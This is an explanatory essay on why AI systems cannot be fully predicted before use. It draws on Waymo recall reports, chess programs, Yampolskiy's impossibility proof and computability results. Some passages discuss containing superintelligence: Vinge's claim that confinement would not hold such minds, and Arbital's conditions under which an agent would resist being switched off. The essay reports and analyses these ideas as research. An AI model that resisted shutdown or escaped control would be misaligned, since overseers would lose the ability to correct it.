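# Why AI systems cannot be fully predicted before use, and what autonomous-vehicle crashes show about it

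## What it means to predict an AI system

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can tell, before they use it, what it will do and how well it will do it. Writers on AI safety often claim both that nobody can fully predict what an advanced AI system will do and that nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet. Self-driving cars offer evidence on both claims because they drive among strangers on public roads and their makers in the United States file public reports on defects.

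On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle and partly in the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. Waymo's fleet had covered more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024.

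### Actions, outcomes, rates and future systems

Someone who calls those cars unpredictable could mean several things. *Action prediction* means saying in advance exactly what a system will do at each step, which for a car includes every turn of the wheel and every touch of the brake. *Outcome prediction* means saying what result the system will bring about, such as the passenger reaching the address, without knowing the steps. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its developers did not know which move it would choose each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses "unpredictability" only for actions, meaning that people cannot "precisely and consistently" say which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. He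 adds that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

People can also predict what a system will do without being able to predict the outcome. A railway timetable fixes where a train will be at every minute, but nobody can tell from it whether a lorry will be on the level crossing.

*Rate prediction* is estimating how often a kind of event will happen, without saying when or where. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the prediction of AI systems as a research field of its own, uses a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. It grades forecasts of the coin with the Brier score: the squared gap between the probability that the forecaster gave and what happened (1 for heads, 0 for tails), so lower is better. The best possible forecaster says 0.7 before every toss and averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the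 coin and always says 0.5 averages 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the rate, then, barely helps with the next toss. Over 10,000 tosses it helps a great deal: the number of heads will almost always fall within 150 or so of 7,000. (This holds only while the coin stays the same and no toss affects another.)

Most people who get into a self-driving car want to know how it is likely to perform on this trip, in this weather. That falls between predicting a single toss and predicting a long-run average. The same paper describes six hypothetical driving systems, A to F, all with an average performance of 62.5%. A simple formula can predict A's performance well from how winding the road is, B's from fog, and C's and D's from both together. No simple formula based on those two features captures a pattern in E's or F's performance. The six systems look the same to a fleet manager who checks only averages,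 but the differences matter to a passenger facing a foggy mountain road, who can use the predictions for A to D to decide when to stay at home.

The paper turns this into a definition. Take a task *i*, a system *s* and a user *u*, and let *V* stand for how well things turn out (safe arrival or not, say). In the simplest case, unpredictability is the average score of the best forecaster one can afford:

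$$Q=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,S\big(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\,\big]$$

Here $F_b$ is the family of forecasting methods available on a budget *b*, $\hat p$ is one such method, *S* is a scoring rule such as Brier's, and *v* is the actual result. The formula measures how well the system's outcomes can be forecast, not the steps it takes to reach them. Predictability also depends on the forecaster. C, for example, is hard to forecast with a one-variable formula but easy with two variables. If chance plays no part in the results and $F_b$ contains every computable method, *Q* is zero in principle, though finding the perfect forecaster may be impossible in practice. A system that fails every time also has a *Q* of zero, so a low *Q* doesn't show that a system works well.

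Another kind of prediction concerns systems that do not exist yet. A company about to pay to train a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) would like to know how accurate the finished model will be, given the computing power, the amount of text and the size of the model. The model has no track record to consult. Broader forecasts concern what the whole field will be able to do several years ahead. Skill at one of these kinds of prediction is weak evidence of skill at another. A laboratory might forecast its next model's average score quite well without knowing which questions the model will get wrong.

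### Two sources of surprise

Waymo began sending out a fix nine days after the Phoenix collisions, so its engineers could soon explain the mistake. But explaining a failure is different from predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this point with the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel, in which the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure.

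Such a robot can surprise its makers in two ways. First, it can respond unexpectedly to a situation they anticipated. Suppose they know it will meet wet leaves on the pavement, so they collect photographs of wet leaves and run tests on them. The robot usually rolls straight over the leaves, but one morning it mistakes a patch of them for a hole and turns back. Second, the robot can respond predictably to a situation they didn't anticipate. Suppose it follows the rule that it must stop and wait whenever something blocks the way, and it meets a street parade. It stops in the middle of the procession and stays there. Any of the engineers could have predicted this if asked, but nobody had thought of parades.

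Both can also happen at once, for example if the robot's vision software has to interpret a stilt-walker. The line between them depends on how much detail the description of the situation includes. The list included "wet leaves" but perhaps not "wet leaves under a low sun", and with enough added detail any odd response becomes a response to a new situation. A workable test is whether the designers would recognise the situation as something they had already dealt with if it were described in the terms they normally use.

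Safety engineers draw much the same distinction. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about the world in which an automated vehicle operates from uncertainty that arises within the system itself. In its invented example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The risk comes from a gap in the specification, since nobody had written down that parked vehicles create hidden areas that may contain a person. That gap exists whatever technology the car uses. If the car relies on machine learning, the training data will have the same gap, because nobody will have thought to label hidden areas. Uncertainty about the world can therefore add to uncertainty within the system.

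*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a real example of a system recognising a situation but responding wrongly. On faster roads, a Waymo car that had detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping. The Phoenix case is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo called encounters of that kind "exceptionally rare", but engineers can anticipate rare events, and Waymo did not state whether its engineers had ever considered these.

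Two terms help distinguish not knowing about a hazard from being to blame for missing it. An *unknown unknown* is a hazard that the designers have not identified, as opposed to one they know about but cannot yet measure or handle. A *foreseeable hazard* is one that a competent designer could have identified beforehand, whether or not this designer did. The parade is both, because the robot's makers missed it but would have found it if they had spent half an hour checking the town's events calendar.

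### Learned systems and distribution shift

A person wrote the plain stopping rule and could point to the line of code that contains it. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) contrast this older way of programming, in which someone writes out the instructions for solving a problem, with machine learning. In machine learning, engineers gather examples of the problem and choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. *Training* adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. The resulting learned system may have picked up that a towed vehicle usually follows behind the vehicle towing it, but no line of code contains that rule. Nolte and colleagues put the number of interacting parameters in the largest models at up to trillions, which is too many for any person to inspect directly.

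*Testing* means running the system on examples that it did not train on and counting its errors. A good test result is a rate prediction, which means it predicts about how often the system will be wrong on similar examples. The prediction depends on that similarity, because the theory behind testing assumes that the examples in training, in testing and in use all come from the same source, with the same mix of cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the example of image-recognition systems that fail on objects under new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background.

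A shift can come from either source of surprise. Engineers who collect all their data in Phoenix and then send the cars to Minneapolis know that it snows there, but they may not know how the software will respond to snow. An unnoticed shift is a different problem because no one will be watching for it.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that learned systems can be unpredictable even when "frozen", meaning that their parameters no longer change, and they name two main causes. The training data may represent parts of the problem poorly, which makes the function's output there unpredictable. Or the function may fit its examples too closely (*overfitting*) and err on inputs that fall between them. Either way, a tiny change in the input can change the output abruptly. Frozen systems matter most for cars because vehicle regulators lean towards forbidding cars to keep learning after approval.

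Some systems also give different outputs for the same input, either because the output depends on an internal state left over from earlier inputs or because the designers built in randomness. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists such randomness among the reasons general AI systems are unpredictable. Nobody can predict the exact actions of these systems without seeing the internal state or the random draw. This variation may have little effect on the outcome, however, as when a chess program picks at random between two moves that both win.

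Hand-written programs are not necessarily transparent either. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a large set of fixed rules can be badly specified and therefore fail on new cases. Testing also has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of AI agents (systems that take actions instead of only answering questions) as limited and lacking standardisation. It adds that some faults, such as reliance on out-of-date information, may show up only in real use.

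### Automated driving and its stated conditions

News reports use "self-driving" for two different products. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The Waymo cars in Phoenix had one, so nobody needed to sit behind the wheel. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. Engineers have to predict what either product will do, but with driver assistance they also have to predict the driver, who must predict the machine well enough to step in before it errs.

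The *operational design domain* (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to operate. Nolte and colleagues give their imaginary car a small ODD of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes, pedestrians, and stationary vehicles of various types. Designers can shrink the ODD if they don't trust the system in part of it. After the trouble with flooded lanes, Waymo placed further weather limits on its operations while it worked on a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the interim update by 20 April 2026.

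A narrower domain leaves fewer situations to think about, but designers can still miss some of them, as they missed the pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles in that small imaginary domain. The domain covers the conditions the designers intend for the vehicle. Its *deployment context* is the full set of conditions in which people actually use it, including the other road users and any systems it connects to. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds a third boundary, the *validity envelope*, which contains the conditions under which a forecaster predicts, with small enough error, that the system will work well enough. Ideally, the domain fits inside the envelope and the deployment context stays inside the domain, but either condition can fail without the other.

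### The two claims, strong and weak

The claims about behaviour and situations each have a strong form and a weak form, and writers switch between the two forms. The strong form is that nobody can usefully predict what an advanced AI system will do, or give a useful account before its release of the situations it will meet. The weak form is that any such prediction or account will be incomplete.

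The writer Vernor Vinge came close to the strong form about behaviour. Yampolskiy quotes his description of science-fiction authors running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with minds greater than ours. Yampolskiy also quotes two people who disagree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we could infer a good deal about the world after superintelligence from the values of whoever builds it, and Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude some futures whatever machines appear. Yampolskiy's own definition is the weak form, because it concerns predicting "precisely and consistently". *Keep the Future Human* calls the unpredictability of general AI systems "quite fundamental", which fits either form. Nolte and colleagues hold the weak form about situations. They say that developers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will encounter over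 its lifetime, but can and should analyse a great deal of it.

A single useful prediction refutes the strong form about behaviour, but only perfect prediction would refute the weak form. A proof that nobody can foresee every action would establish the weak form without supporting the strong one. Similarly, a crash in circumstances that no engineer had imagined shows that one company's list of anticipated circumstances was incomplete, but the list could still have been useful.

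The weak form is also true of coins and human drivers, so it is not enough to determine whether a system is fit for use. Yampolskiy accepts it and concludes that perfectly safe AI cannot be achieved, but that safer AI is still worth pursuing. Whether a prediction is useful depends on its purpose. An insurer setting premiums for a large fleet can work with a crash rate, but the passenger on the foggy mountain road needs a forecast for one trip.

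## Predicting an agent more capable than its predictor

A machine that outperforms people at some task may be hard to predict because, if it finds better moves than its makers can, they presumably can't name those moves in advance. Nobody can reliably predict a coin toss either, but that is because the result depends on details of the throw that nobody measures. The argument about capability is nearly as old as machine learning, and people tend to overstate what it supports.

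### A checkers program and an unwritten story

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. A mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he took his evidence from checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing programs gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces could move, and chose the move with the highest total. Learning programs also stopped from time to time to go over past games and look for the weights that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. That person had chosen every feature on the list and still could not foresee the tactics, or even the weights. (The program remained clumsy in the endgame,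 because it kept to the same strategy when the board was nearly empty.)

Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it. Yampolskiy opens his paper with the line under the title of Wiener's 1960 article, that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". In the context of the article, the most important part of that line is the speed at which the strategies develop.

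Vinge, a mathematician and writer, came to the subject when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this difficulty to forecasting, arguing that once technology produces minds greater than ours, people will have to discard their models of the future. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

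In the same essay, however, Vinge made predictions about the minds beyond the wall, including that physical confinement would not hold them and that they would probably exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech allows. He also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. A *weakly* superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a *strongly* superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone can't supply. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

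### Deep Blue and its random double

*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains the argument using IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play those moves and be as good at chess as Deep Blue. Its programmers therefore couldn't build a program that played better than they did and still foresee its exact moves. They still knew how it chose between positions, so they knew it would choose moves that it calculated would help it win.

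Deep Blue's builders knew its goal was to win, but that did not tell them whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Its goal was the same in both matches, but Kasparov won in 1996, as Boyd points out in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, and Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Yampolskiy mentions only Deep Blue's win. The builders could reasonably expect the machine to beat almost any human, but to predict a win against Kasparov they also needed evidence of its strength. The margin of one point in six games suggests that a confident forecast would have been rash even in 1997.

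In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks what it means to believe in a skill that one can't follow. He describes a weak chess player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player's best guess at any move is whatever looks good to a weak player, whichever grandmaster is moving. Believing that Kasparov is better changes the weak player's prediction of how the game will end, but not the guesses about individual moves. Yudkowsky also gives the everyday example of a friend driving someone to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, and needs to know only that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

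Predictable results from unpredictable steps are common wherever a device corrects for disturbances, even if the device is simple. One reader gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Chess differs because the difficulty remains even when the predictor has full information about the current situation. Someone who reads the thermometer can say whether the thermostat will switch the heating on, but a chess player who sees the whole board still can't say what Deep Blue will do.

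Arbital illustrates this oddity with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a club player facing Deep Blue writes down, on every turn, how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. With 20 legal moves and no idea which is best, the player can give each one 5%, and those figures will be well calibrated, meaning that moves rated at 5% are played 5% of the time. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the player's percentages. The player therefore has the same forecast for RandomBlue's next move as for Deep Blue's, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

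Strictly speaking, those two expectations conflict. If the player could multiply the percentages through every possible game, the overall chance of winning would be the same against both opponents. No human can do that calculation. The player's belief about the result comes instead from knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves because they lead to wins.

A move that the player had rated as very unlikely is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because the program has probably found something the player missed, but good news if RandomBlue makes it, because the random draw has probably produced a bad move.

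### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy turns the chess argument into a short proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Its steps are these:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
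4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof's first step has to be about all of the system's decisions, because people can predict some of them. When exactly one move gives checkmate, a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will play it without becoming any better at chess. A conjuror who forces a card on a brilliant physicist has predicted the physicist's decision without learning any physics. The proof therefore rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly, and someone who got 99% right would not be a counterexample. The conclusion is still not trivial, because the difference between a very strong player and a slightly stronger one may come down to a couple of moves in a game, and those could be the moves that the predictor misses.

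The second step, from predicting a decision to being able to make it, works well in chess because a player only has to name a move to play it. Even in chess, though, this step ignores time. A predictor that took a year over each move might find every move the machine finds in a few minutes, but it would still lose any game played with a clock. Extra time could in principle make a weakly superhuman mind predictable, because that mind does nothing a person couldn't do more slowly, but this would help little in practice. Vinge imagines a captive mind whose keepers think a million times more slowly than it does, so they would need about 2,700 years to work through one day of its thoughts.

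Predicting an agent from its past behaviour takes less work. Wiener observed that good chess players study their particular opponent's habits, and that Admiral Nelson judged his enemies' skill from their earlier battles. Someone who has watched a program answer the same opening with the same reply 200 times can predict the next reply without knowing why it is good. The method stops working in new positions, where a stronger player has the most room to surprise.

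Developers usually have the system itself, which is better than a log. If Deep Blue uses no randomness, a second copy given the same position and thinking time will choose the same move. A person who runs the copy first can therefore predict every decision without understanding any of them. A defender of the proof can answer that the predictor is now a person plus a machine, and that this pair is as good at chess as Deep Blue, so the contradiction never arises. That seems right, but it limits the conclusion to people working unaided, which excludes the companies that release AI systems.

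A copy of an agent predicts the original only if it receives the same inputs, and nobody knows today what inputs the agent will receive next month. The copy also has to do everything the original does. Whether a general shortcut could exist is a question for computability theory.

The third step, that two agents who make the same decisions are equally smart, relies on a measure of smartness. In chess, that measure can be the chance of winning, which is the same for two players who always choose the same moves. Lewis argues in *General capability* that no good scale exists for general intelligence. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, help predict who will beat whom but don't translate into anything outside the contest. "As smart as" therefore has a clear meaning within a game but a rather vague one outside it, where the proof is supposed to apply.

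Greater intelligence is also neither necessary nor sufficient for unpredictability. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. An agent less competent than people can still be uncontainable if it searches options that humans find awkward to explore. He suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, people already know how to play perfectly, so even the cleverest opponent can at best draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

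A modest version of the claim holds despite these objections. An unaided person can't predict every decision of a system that beats people by making better choices. Yampolskiy doesn't claim much more, because he accepts statistical prediction, though he expects its limits to be most severe for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar fields. He also quotes a consequence known as *Vinge's Principle*, that anyone who builds an agent smarter than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. The designer has to rely on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the agent chooses.

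### Putting a number on surprise

Yampolskiy proposes *Bayesian surprise* as a measure of unpredictability. It compares what an observer believed before seeing something (the *prior*) with what the observer believes afterwards (the *posterior*). For a set of hypotheses *h* and an observation *x*, the surprise in bits is

$$D=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose a spectator is watching an anonymous chess player online and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it is a club player and a 0.1 chance that it is a strong program. The anonymous player then makes a strange move, one that a club player would make 2% of the time and a program 18% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. The two are equal, so the spectator's belief moves to 0.5 and 0.5, and the surprise is

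$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.42+1.16=0.74\ \text{bits}$$

For comparison, a shift from an even split to complete certainty measures exactly 1 bit. The measure isn't symmetrical. If later moves took the spectator back from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1, that shift would measure about 0.53 bits.

An improbable event may cause no Bayesian surprise. If the spectator knows that the player is RandomBlue, choosing evenly among 20 moves, each move has a 5% chance, but seeing it changes no belief about who is playing or how. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, argue similarly that people are surprised when an event undermines the model they were using, and that improbability alone is not enough. The distinction fits a remark that Yampolskiy quotes from *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, that the unpredictability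 of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness". A strange move from Deep Blue, unlike one from RandomBlue, changes what the spectator believes about the position.

Bayesian surprise is a flawed measure of how hard an agent is to predict, because it depends on which hypotheses the observer is weighing. A spectator who is already certain that the player is Deep Blue gets a score of zero on the question of who is playing, but still can't predict the next move. Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted. Nobody can check this without a scale of intelligence. The rule also fits awkwardly with the example of Kasparov and Mr. G, because a weak player who makes identical guesses about both has no obvious reason to expect a bigger surprise from Kasparov.

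### What people might still foresee

Yampolskiy quotes replies to Vinge that Bostrom and Nielsen wrote in 1998. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several such agents competed, economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. His more ambitious argument, based on the builders' values, assumed that a superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world to suit the values people gave it. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. The world should end up near one of those states, which Bostrom called attractors.

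Bostrom offered this tentatively, and the method works only if both the builders succeed in giving the system the values they intend and the list of plausible values is short. Predicting that a superintelligence will colonise space also assumes that it has a goal for which more space is useful, although that is true of a great many possible goals.

Nielsen's argument from physics does not depend on assumptions about values. He accepted that forecasts might become much less reliable but called it ridiculous to say that no useful ones would remain. Yampolskiy takes an example from Arbital about chemistry. People know the rules of chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

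Exclusions like this are only as good as people's knowledge of the field. They are much weaker in human psychology, for example, where discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. In the worst case, an agent uses facts its observers don't know, and they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky calls this *strong* cognitive uncontainability and gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but could not tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool the house. They could still predict that the house would end up cool if they knew that the designer was competent and wanted that result.

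The argument from *instrumental convergence* is an attempt to predict an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal. Agents with very different final goals may want many of the same things along the way, such as energy. Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They don't know its purpose, but they see superconducting cables and can guess that it moves electrical power efficiently, which would help with almost any purpose. Observers may therefore know more about how an agent will pursue its final goal than about what that goal is.

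Yampolskiy writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. That is a strong prediction for a paper on unpredictability, and he mentions "additional analysis" without setting it out. Deep Blue is a reason for caution. More electricity might have helped it win, but it didn't try to get any because it considered only chess moves. Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't tip the board over.

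Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* more carefully states the conditions for one convergent behaviour, resistance to being switched off. The agent would have to know that it is a computer with an off switch and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if someone uses the switch. It would also have to plan backwards from its goals to its actions across many areas. This conditional prediction is more useful than a universal law because people can check whether a particular system has those abilities.

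### When the outcome is the surprise

The passenger being driven to the airport relied on knowing what the driver wanted. If the driver secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight, the passenger's forecast gets worse as the driver's skill improves. People often try to infer an agent's goal from the results of its past actions, and Arbital recommends this where a simple description fits the record. But several goals can fit the same record. A friend who has driven a guest to the airport after every visit may want the guest to make the flight, or may just want the guest to leave. The friend would act the same way with either goal until a flight was cancelled.

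Misdescribing the goal has much the same effect. Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because the factory fills with bottles nobody will buy. He also considers a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. In both cases the machine follows its instructions. Anyone who took the factory's instructions literally could have predicted the pile of bottles. The owner expected profit because that was the reason for making bottles, but the factory was programmed only to maximize output.

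Even a correctly stated goal may cover only part of what people care about. A chess result depends only on the final position, so the builders of Deep Blue could ignore how the game reached it. In most tasks, how the goal is reached also matters. Yampolskiy claims that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are unsafe or have harmful side effects. He doesn't count these paths, and it isn't clear how anyone could, but the problem is real. For example, a passenger could correctly predict that a driver will reach the airport on time without predicting that the driver will run every red light on the way.

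## What computability theory rules out

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer. It shows that no tool can work out in advance, for every program, what that program will do. A safety inspector would like such a tool because it would avoid the need to run a copy of each program. The theorems are not in dispute, but people often draw conclusions about AI that don't follow from them.

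### Programs that may never stop

Some programs finish and others run for ever. It can be hard to tell which a program will do, even when the program is simple. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Proving whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

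Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H's answer about D is, so H is wrong about at least one program.

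H could still be right about a great many others. The theorem excludes only a procedure that is right about all of them.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* covers any question about what a program computes if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. For example, no general procedure can tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

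### From halting to harm

A short argument extends the halting problem to safety. For any program P that only calculates, and so can't hurt anyone, we can build a second program, Q, that runs P and then, if P finishes, opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. Q harms people exactly when P halts. Someone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore find out whether any P halts by checking the matching Q. Since no procedure can do that for every P, no harm-checker can be right about every program. The same argument applies to harmless behaviour, such as printing a comma.

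*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to a superintelligent machine. It defines containment as a control program that lets the machine act if its actions won't harm people and stops it otherwise. Such a program needs a harm-checker. To extend the argument from arbitrary programs to this machine, the paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any such program. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

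Alfonseca and colleagues note that a checker could still have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it isn't zero. They point out that people use phone apps even though nobody has proved that opening one won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle that question.

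The paper's example of the *busy beaver* shows what undecidability looks like in individual cases. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine of its size can. No single algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. Each size has an answer that some algorithm can find, but these algorithms must become more complex without limit. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with five internal states ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024.

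### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram made a related claim about processes that run for a limited time. A process is *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps. Wolfram suggested that such processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. If an AI system were irreducible, nobody could predict its exact state without running it or doing an equally long calculation.

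Wolfram based the claim on experiments with *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a less detailed description of these patterns might be predictable. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with one coarse cell. Write *a* for the row of cells, *f* for one step of the original rule and *P* for the replacement of blocks. They then looked for a coarse rule *g* that satisfied

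$$P\big(f^{N}(a)\big)=g\big(P(a)\big)$$

for every starting row. Running the original rule for *N* steps and then discarding detail has to give the same result as discarding the detail first and running the coarse rule once. The match must be exact.

They found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for instance, looks random in detail. But if its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, it becomes a very simple rule under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. This happens because three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier. A solid stretch of 2,001 black cells will therefore shrink to 201 after 900 steps, which can be calculated without running them.

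The figure of 240 overstates the success, because some of the coarse descriptions discard very little and others discard nearly everything. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, rule 110, which can carry out any computation, is the only one of the 256 with such a proof. The simple coarse rule they found for it correctly predicts an irreducible system, but only in the uninteresting respect that one five-cell pattern never appears after the start.

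Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a more useful example, rule 184. It models one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward whenever the cell ahead is empty. If we record only the number of cars in each pair of cells, an exact coarse rule shows where the jams will be. Physicists use the same idea to predict the pressure of a gas. *Prediction* (2010) estimates that an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules and notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

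Irreducibility therefore limits predicting actions much more than predicting outcomes. An inspector still needs a coarse description that keeps the facts that matter, and harm can depend on a detail, such as one wrong digit in a dose. Such a description is also hard to find. Israeli and Goldenfeld had 65,534 ways to assign black or white to the possible blocks of four cells, and blocks of five allow more than four billion. An AI system is far larger than an automaton with eight entries in its rule table.

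### From all programs to one program

The halting argument concerns all possible programs, but a developer wants to know about a particular one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes this objection using the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is easy to predict. Researchers have also proved that a whole operating system meets its specification. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

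Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that highly intelligent systems are unpredictable, but they accept the objection. They note that, by the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They still think one part of the argument survives. Large language models with external storage can in principle simulate any Turing machine (the idealised computer in Turing's proof), so developers who call such a system safe have to show that its harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs.

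CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction would make systems whose job is to write software less useful. One such system, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, largely built the tool that came second in a 2026 contest for tools that check neural networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

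Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it receives no new input and uses no randomness, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An inspector could find out which by running it until it stops or repeats a state, but only in principle, because a memory of 1,000 bits already has about 10³⁰¹ states. A question with a time limit, such as whether a program will do something within an hour, is more practical to decide, because an inspector can run a copy for that long. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations.

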